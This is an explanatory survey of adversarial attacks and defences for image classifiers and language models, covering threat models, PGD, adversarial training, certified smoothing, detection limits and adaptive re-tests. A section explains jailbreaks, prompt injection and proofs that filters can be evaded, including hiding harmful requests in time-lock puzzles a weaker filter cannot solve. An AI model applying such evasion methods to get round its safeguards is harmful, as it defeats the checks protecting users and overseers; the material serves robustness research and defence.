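# Defences against adversarial attacks: testing whether they generalise and judging partial robustness

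## Evasion attacks and what a defence is asked to do

Developers build an image classifier by tuning a program's millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, on labelled photographs until the program labels most new photographs correctly. An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model at the time of use, without changing its parameters, so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning and raises different problems. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces evasion attacks back to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks.

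*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) provided what became the textbook example. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph changed the label that GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, gave it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces both images, a clean picture of a panda and an altered one that the classifier labels a gibbon. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference.

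Such a small change works because the attacker chooses its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each input value in the image would increase the classifier's error, then shifted each value slightly in the direction that increased it. If a model responds to n inputs with weights of average size m, a shift of ε in each input can change the response by as much as ε × m × n. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs, so these small shifts can add up to a large change in the response, while the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

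### The threat model and the budget

No defence can stop an attacker who may do anything, so a claim of robustness must specify which attackers it covers. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

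An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to label a malicious program as harmless, not the reverse. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see its parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes a weaker minimum assumption, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries. Hiding the parameters gives limited protection because an image that fools one network often fools another, so a black-box attacker can prepare the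 attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target.

Threat models usually limit the size of the change an attacker can make. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the two common ways to measure it are L-infinity and L2. An 8-bit colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest shift in any one of those numbers. An L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all the numbers at once, each up or down by as much as 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.

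*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark, uses budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. An attacker with the L2 budget could change one number by half the range, or change every number by little more than 2/255. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

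These budgets are meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. An L-infinity budget of half the pixel range is too large, because it lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

Small perturbation budgets can also exclude the changes that real attackers make. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which would usually exceed a budget of 8/255 by a wide margin. Resisting small changes is therefore far from sufficient. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model "highly limited", but defend it on the grounds that a model which cannot resist even small changes will almost certainly not resist realistic ones.

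### Robust accuracy, and why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a change δ:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\ \right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier gives the right label for every δ within the budget, and 0 if any of them causes a mistake. The expectation, E, averages this over the test images. Because the minimum is inside the average, the attacker chooses a separate δ for each image.

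Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a model of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known fast method always works. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for a δ within the budget that makes the model misclassify an image, and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the search fails, they cannot tell whether no such δ exists or the attack missed it. Accuracy under any real attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which may be equal or far lower. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's output on a given input.

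Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that *no* attack works. Passing many tests does not show this. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may still find one.

Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The most powerful attacks on image classifiers follow gradients, which measure how the error responds to each small change in the input. Some defences make these gradients useless without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. For instance, a defence may round the input so coarsely that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can succeed by finding them another way. This helps explain why later attacks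 have defeated so many published defences.

The definition also has no term for the attacker's effort. If breaking one model takes a second and breaking another takes ten, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counts the two as equally robust. That reading of the formula is correct, but it is less clearly the right way to judge a deployed safeguard, because the time and money an attack takes can determine whether anyone attempts it.

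### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. For an L-infinity budget it runs like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, with respect to the image. The parameters stay fixed.
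3. Keep only the sign of the gradient, and move every number in the image one step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a number has left the budget, pull it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong label.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the parameters and L for the loss:

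$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

If one number in an image is 120 and the budget is 8, the permitted range is 112 to 128. With steps of 2, a random start at 117 and a gradient that stays positive, the number climbs through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The other numbers change at the same time, and since the gradient depends on all of them together, its sign for this one may flip partway through. The panda attack used a related but cruder method, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε.

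PGD is a local search, so it could get stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that a model which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They conceded that rare, isolated points with much higher loss might still exist, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that search without gradients.

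Adversarial training turns the attack into a teaching method. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current model, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats the process with the next batch. The attacks have to be generated afresh each time because each adjustment changes which alterations do harm. By Danskin's theorem, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss at the inner worst case also reduces the outer quantity. The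 theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still observed the loss falling steadily.

They trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way with ε = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a twenty-step version. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by more than ten percentage points, and even 45.8% is an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it further.

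The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached after ordinary training. Its seven attack steps also add seven gradient computations to every training update. When Mądry and colleagues instead trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks adapted to that narrow set of altered images and had no robustness against PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even when that attack seems to be the strongest available.

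### Counting several attacks together

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and the accuracy they report depends on how they combine the results. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images. Attack A breaks 3,000 of these and attack B breaks 3,500, including 1,500 that both break. Accuracy is 64% under A and 59% under B. But an attacker who has both can try each on every image and keep whichever works. The two attacks together break 3,000 + 3,500 − 1,500 = 5,000 images, leaving 4,400. Union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack in the set, is therefore 44%.

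Reporting only the lower of the two accuracies would overstate this classifier's robustness by 15 points. Union accuracy has to be counted image by image, because the separate totals don't show how many images fell to both attacks. It would be 59% if every image that fell to A also fell to B, and 29% if no image fell to both.

The sets of images on which different attacks succeed overlap to varying degrees. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives this as a reason for combining attacks, since two of them can produce similar accuracy on the same model yet succeed on different images. Carlini and colleagues also recommend the image-by-image count, but add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. A gap as wide as the one in the example is therefore probably not typical of attacks that share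 a threat model.

The same counting applies across different types of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish the average error over several types from the error against an attacker who picks the worst type for each input. They consider the second more natural for security. Even the second measure can overstate robustness, since an attacker may also combine two types, such as a slight rotation and a little pixel noise.

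### Four things that "generalises" can mean

Researchers who say that a defence generalises may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim may be that the defence holds against stronger attacks within its own threat model, meaning attacks that use the same measure and budget but search better. Any report of robust accuracy already implies this claim, because robust accuracy refers to every allowed change. If a better attack brings a reported 99% down to 80%, the original result was wrong, and Carlini and colleagues ask later authors to cite the 80%.

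A defence that holds under its stated threat model may still fail under others. The attacker might use a larger ε, use an L2 budget where the defender planned for L-infinity, or rotate the picture. Such a failure does not contradict the defender's claim, and Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, though they think it well worth publishing. For anyone who deploys the model, it may matter more than whether the original claim holds. Tramèr and Boneh point out that defences tailored to one type of change typically guarantee nothing against other types and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to them.

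Apparent success across threat models also needs checking. Mądry and colleagues found that their network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, resisted sizeable L2 changes even though it was trained against L-infinity attacks. Tramèr and Boneh later showed that L-infinity training on MNIST masks the gradients that attacks using other distance measures rely on, so the network may have been less resistant to L2 changes than it appeared.

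A claim that a defence generalises to other datasets normally means that its training procedure works when repeated on new data, not that one trained model carries over. Mądry and colleagues' procedure gave 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest PGD attacks they tried. MNIST accuracy was higher even though the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, roughly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a digit stays legible under a good deal of grey, so a good result on MNIST alone is weak evidence for a defence.

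The recipe may also depend on the size or design of the network, so it may not work for other models. In the same experiments, small networks that could learn the digits well by ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Larger networks did not fail this way, and the worst-case loss fell as the networks grew.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models also face evasion attacks. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to give help it was built to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and makes the model act against its user's aims. NIST attributes these attacks partly to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, with nothing that firmly separates them.

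Neither attack has an agreed budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this difference from attacks on image classifiers to what counts as a failure. The right answer for an image classifier depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. Researchers therefore need a budget that limits changes to the image so that it still shows a cat. A jailbreak aims at an output that the model should never give, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original to stay close to and may use any text of any length.

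Without a budget, much of the earlier apparatus no longer applies, because there is no ε to put in the formula and no boundary to project back to. Text comes in discrete units, so gradients guide the search poorly, and Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that the best attacks often came from human experts rather than from optimisation. Success is also harder to recognise. A classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement. Evaluators often leave that decision to another language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. Success is easier to recognise with prompt injections, since it is usually clear whether the model has, for example, sent an email it should not have sent.

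Researchers could set artificial limits on the attacker, for example by allowing only the addition of a fixed-length prefix. Rando and colleagues favour more work on narrow, well-defined problems of this sort, but observe that the field has mostly gone straight to studying attackers without limits. Instead of robust accuracy, evaluators generally report an attack success rate, which may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that are breached. The two can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at the same target has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

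## What theory proves about limits and guarantees

A certificate rules out every attack within its budget on a particular input, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Theorists have also proved limits, showing that a defender cannot have certain desirable properties together. Both kinds of result depend on assumptions, and real images or prompts may not satisfy the assumptions behind some of the best-known limits.

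### Randomised smoothing

Proving robustness directly for a large network usually takes too much computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round this by proving it for a second classifier built on top of the network. Their classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise shifts every number in the image independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a network f, the smoothed classifier g is:

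$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\left[f(x+\eta)=c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose there are two classes, and f labels a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies "cat". If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. When δ is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the share labelled "cat" cannot fall far.

To find out how far it can fall, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst network that is consistent with p. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, this network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the side the attacker is leaving. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of it falls. After the shift, the share of "cat" labels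 is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). That stays above one half, and g keeps its label, as long as the L2 size of the shift is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. This radius exceeds the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

The same certificate is much weaker against an L-infinity attacker, who may change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. If each number changes by ε, the L2 size of the change is ε × √3072, or about 55ε. The certificate's L2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers every L-infinity change only up to 0.64/55, or about 3/255. The usual budget is 8/255. To certify that budget with the same noise, the network would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

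R is the largest radius that can be proved from p alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any shift longer than R, some network with the same p would change its label. The actual network may well resist larger shifts, but proving that would require more information about it.

Unusually, the proof assumes nothing about the network's design or training, so it applies to networks of any size. Nobody knows p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, which the method reaches only if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

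Adding more noise (a larger σ) gives larger certificates but hides more of the image. The table gives ImageNet results from 2019, with each L2 radius converted to the L-infinity change it covers on a 224×224-pixel image.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Images labelled correctly and certified | Images labelled correctly without an attack | L-infinity change covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.3/255 |
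| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

The certificate in the top row covers L-infinity changes of up to about a third of one step in an 8-bit file. It also covers more concentrated changes, such as shifting 100 pixels by about 12 steps each, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8/255. None of the certificates covers a noticeable rotation, because even a slight rotation changes many pixel values by large amounts.

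Using a different noise distribution can change the shape of the certified region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric noise that certifies regions extending further in some directions than in others, and also covers negative results about smoothing. All such certificates require a limit on what the attacker may do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a language model's average vulnerability is at most one minus its robustness if every attack stays within a set distance of the original input. Jailbreaks and prompt injections do not stay within any such distance, so the bound does not apply to them.

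### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Smoothing lowers accuracy on clean images, as adversarial training does. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple classification task in which no method could make a classifier robust without such a loss, even with unlimited data.

In their task, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input's first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one of these features alone is almost useless for predicting y. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature.

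An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label. Their average then centres on −0.03y, and a classifier that uses it is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature, which is either 1 or −1, keeps its sign because a shift of 0.06 is too small to flip it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task faces the same conflict. One with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

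$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where δ is now the permitted error rate. With p = 0.95, clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. The number comes from counting the cases in which the strong feature is misleading, which make up 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases, and must follow the weak ones in the rest. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look just like them by reversing the weak features. The classifier then gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, which is 19%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy both with and without an attack.

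In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disputed that real images resemble this task. Accuracy and robustness conflict in the task because its two classes overlap, so a small change can make a typical input of one class typical of the other. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, or about 54/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move an image less than a sixth of that distance. The margin was narrowest in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. After the researchers removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, the smallest distance in SVHN was three times the usual budget.

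They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the altered picture is less than r from the set of cat pictures and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "cat".

This proof shows that such a classifier exists but does not give a way to learn it. Using the classifier requires knowing the distance to every possible cat picture, and a developer has only a sample. The measured distances between classes also come from samples, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution, though they argue that very close pairs from different classes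 must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

The networks Yang and colleagues trained still showed a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network scored 93.8% on clean images and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack. Their most robust network scored 52.3% under that attack and 84.7% on clean images. Much of the shortfall under attack appeared only on new images. One adversarially trained network scored about 93% under attack on its training images but 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

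The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark, and that trained models might still rely on fragile features. Yang and colleagues' measurements make it hard to treat the toy task as proof that accuracy and robustness must conflict on CIFAR-10. But a proof that such a classifier exists does not help a developer who has to train a model with present methods, which normally still reduce clean accuracy when they make a model more robust.

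### When resisting one attack means yielding to another

Tramèr and Boneh used almost the same toy task to test whether one classifier can resist two types of change. Besides the L-infinity attacker, they considered an L1 attacker, whose budget limits the total size of all the shifts. An L1 budget of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1. Spread over the 10,000 weak features, the same budget barely changes their sum, which is about 300 on average. The strong feature is therefore safe from the L-infinity attacker, and the weak features are safe from the L1 attacker.

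One proof shows that, for a data distribution with one strong feature and several weak ones, no classifier can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over an L-infinity attacker and an L1 attacker. The L-infinity attacker can reverse the weak features of an input labelled +1, so that it usually has a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. The L1 attacker can produce inputs with exactly the same distribution by flipping the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so every answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

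A similar result holds for classifiers facing both L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts of the picture. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, where N is 49 for shifts of up to three pixels each way. A classifier that uses the strong feature may fail to find it after it moves, while one that ignores it must rely on features that noise can reverse. The average error is again close to one half for large N.

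An attacker can mix two types of change, using part of each budget. A linear classifier that withstands each of two attacks that limit distance, such as L1 and L-infinity, provably withstands any such mixture of them. This guarantee does not extend to noise combined with rotation, which can succeed where each would fail alone.

Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data. Yang and colleagues' objection probably applies here too, because the proof requires attacked inputs from different classes to coincide. However, Yang and colleagues measured separation only for L-infinity changes. The theorem is better read as an explanation of how training against one attack can increase vulnerability to another. Networks show a milder version of this conflict. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several attacks together usually lowered accuracy by five to ten percentage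 points compared with training against each alone.

### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

A defender might reject altered images instead of trying to label them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector which works against changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that resists changes of size ε/2. Researchers had long considered rejecting altered images easier than classifying them correctly.

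The new classifier runs the detector on an input and returns the input's predicted label if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's predicted label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, and we search within ε/2 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts. The search will always find one, because the original image is within that range and a good detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε from the original. The detector handles every change of that size correctly, so any input it accepts there has the right label. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

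This classifier is impractical because the search is intractable for a neural network, but Tramèr used it to check whether published claims were plausible. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector for L2 changes of up to 4. It missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly rejected at most 20% of clean images, and its underlying network mislabelled 5%. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector would handle 56% of images correctly. The theorem would then imply that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, whereas the best that Tramèr knew of reached 10%. On MNIST, the same researchers claimed success against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, a budget that would often let an attacker replace the digit with one from another class.

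Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, a breakthrough none of their creators had claimed. Most of the creators had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Tailored attacks later broke several of these detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already broken ten earlier proposals in the same way.

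The theorem requires only that the distance measure obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. L2 and L-infinity distances obey it, but the usual measure of a sticker-like patch on an image does not. Concluding that a detector's claim must be wrong also requires assuming that unlimited computing time when the classifier is used would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr gives evidence for this assumption but does not prove it. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a shortage of data rather than computation.

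Results for certified defences fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at ε = 8/255. Readers can therefore compare a detector's claimed accuracy at ε with that of the best classifiers at ε/2. A large lead is a good reason to doubt the claim, but a detector without one may still be broken.

### A bound for attacks the defender did not foresee

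The results so far concern threat models that the defender knows. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked how much worse a model can do against an attacker the defender did not plan for. They describe a threat model as a set of permitted inputs around each original. The defender trains against a source set S, and the real attacker uses a target set T. They call the attacker unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. If S allows L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, for example, T might allow changes of up to 12/255, or the original changes plus small distortions of shape. A new attack that lies inside S does not count as unforeseen, because the worst case over S already covers it.

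Their bound treats a network as two parts. A feature extractor h turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier turns that list into a decision. The variation of h over a threat model N is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted inputs, averaged over images:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ \max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)}\ \lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert\ \right]$$

Writing L_S and L_T for the expected worst-case loss against each attacker, the bound is

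$$L_T - L_S \ \le\ \rho\,\sigma_{G}\,V(h,T)$$

Here σ_G limits how fast the final classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The worst input in T and the worst input in S both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than the variation, and their losses differ by at most the variation multiplied by σ_G and ρ. If the variation is 0.2 and σ_G times ρ is 2, the loss can rise by at most 0.4.

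The defender cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation over T given the variation over S. If such a function exists, the defender can lower the bound by reducing variation over S, which is measurable. But it cannot exist in general if S contains only the original image, because the variation over S is then zero for every network, regardless of its variation over T. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors when S limits one distance measure and T adds a budget in another. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured variation in 315 saved versions of 15 networks and found a straight-line limit that held for all of them, for four pairs of L2 and L-infinity threat models.

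Even where the function exists, Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may predict actual loss poorly. In practice, the bound has been useful as a guide to training. Adding a penalty for variation raised one CIFAR-10 network's union accuracy over several attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The improved network still misclassifies about seven in eight images under at least one of the attacks, so the penalty is far from guaranteeing robustness to unforeseen attacks.

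### Impossibility results for language-model filters

Since 2025, theorists have turned to language models, where attackers usually face no limit on how much they can change the input. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation with no enforced separation. Current transformers, the networks behind most language models, fit that description. The result rules out a guarantee for all inputs but leaves open how rare or difficult successful attacks could become.

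Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They proved that a wrapper cannot have all of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every resulting output safe.

A one-dimensional example shows why a continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must also let through a prompt that is not safe. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own harm score, and count scores below 0.5 as safe. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, however close to 0.5 it is. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must then also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 does not count as safe. The general proof needs the prompt space to be connected, meaning one can move from safe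 to unsafe prompts without a jump. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

A single prompt exactly on the threshold is a mild failure. Bhatt and colleagues can show that a whole region stays unsafe only if, near the boundary, the harm score rises faster in some direction than the wrapper can bring it down. They report that this condition held in the two models they tested that had an unsafe region.

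Many real safeguards fall outside the theorem, including filters that refuse a prompt outright, classifiers with a sharp cut-off, checks on the output, and training the model itself, as Bhatt and colleagues state. The theorem also assumes continuity, which is an idealisation because text is discrete. Their version for finite sets of prompts shows that a wrapper which makes everything safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A developer may be content with that if one of the prompts was a request for help with a weapon.

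In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is some language model and some source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The harmful request is inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

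The proof realistically assumes that filters use less compute than the models they protect. Developers want this, and Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of how to filter the filter itself. The model in the proof is much less realistic, because they designed it to solve such puzzles and act on the contents. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptographic systems have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Their theorem refutes any claim that a low-compute input filter must work for every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how often a particular filter fails on a particular model.

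Ball and colleagues also proved that output filters can fail even when they have more computing power than the model. This result holds only when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as a discriminatory rule buried in a long business plan might be. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved a related result that is less discouraging for defenders. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, they dropped the perturbation budget and instead required that the attacker's inputs be hard to tell from natural ones. They showed that for every classification task that a small enough learner can master, there is either an attacker with computing resources S that can defeat every defender with much less than √S, or a defender with resources S that can withstand every attacker with much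 less than √S, or both. If S is a trillion operations, √S is a million. The theorem does not establish which of the two exists for a given task, so it does not guarantee that any actual defence works.

The choice does not hold for tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text. Gluch and colleagues constructed such a task in which, just below that quadratic gap, no attack defeats every defender and no fixed model withstands every attacker. A defender can still succeed by doing extra computation after receiving the input. The task is artificial, and the proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, but the result gives formal support to a 2025 experimental finding by Zaremba and colleagues that language models can become more robust when they spend more computation on each query.

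## Published image defences re-tested with tailored attacks

Most published defences come without a certificate. Their developers report accuracy under the attacks they ran, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. To find out how much lower the true value is, other researchers design adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence. Since 2017, such attacks on dozens of image defences have usually reduced accuracy far below the reported figure, often to zero.

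### Three large re-tests

Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting altered images. Six were much weaker than believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there, because this attacker used a stronger general attack than the detectors' creators had. One detector had caught 99% of the images produced by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, while also rejecting 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew the detectors' parameters could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

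Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One checked MNIST digits for unusual patterns, which were more common in attacked digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the image, where clean digits are almost always pure black and the attacks had left faint traces. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, and the detector found no difference between clean and attacked ones.

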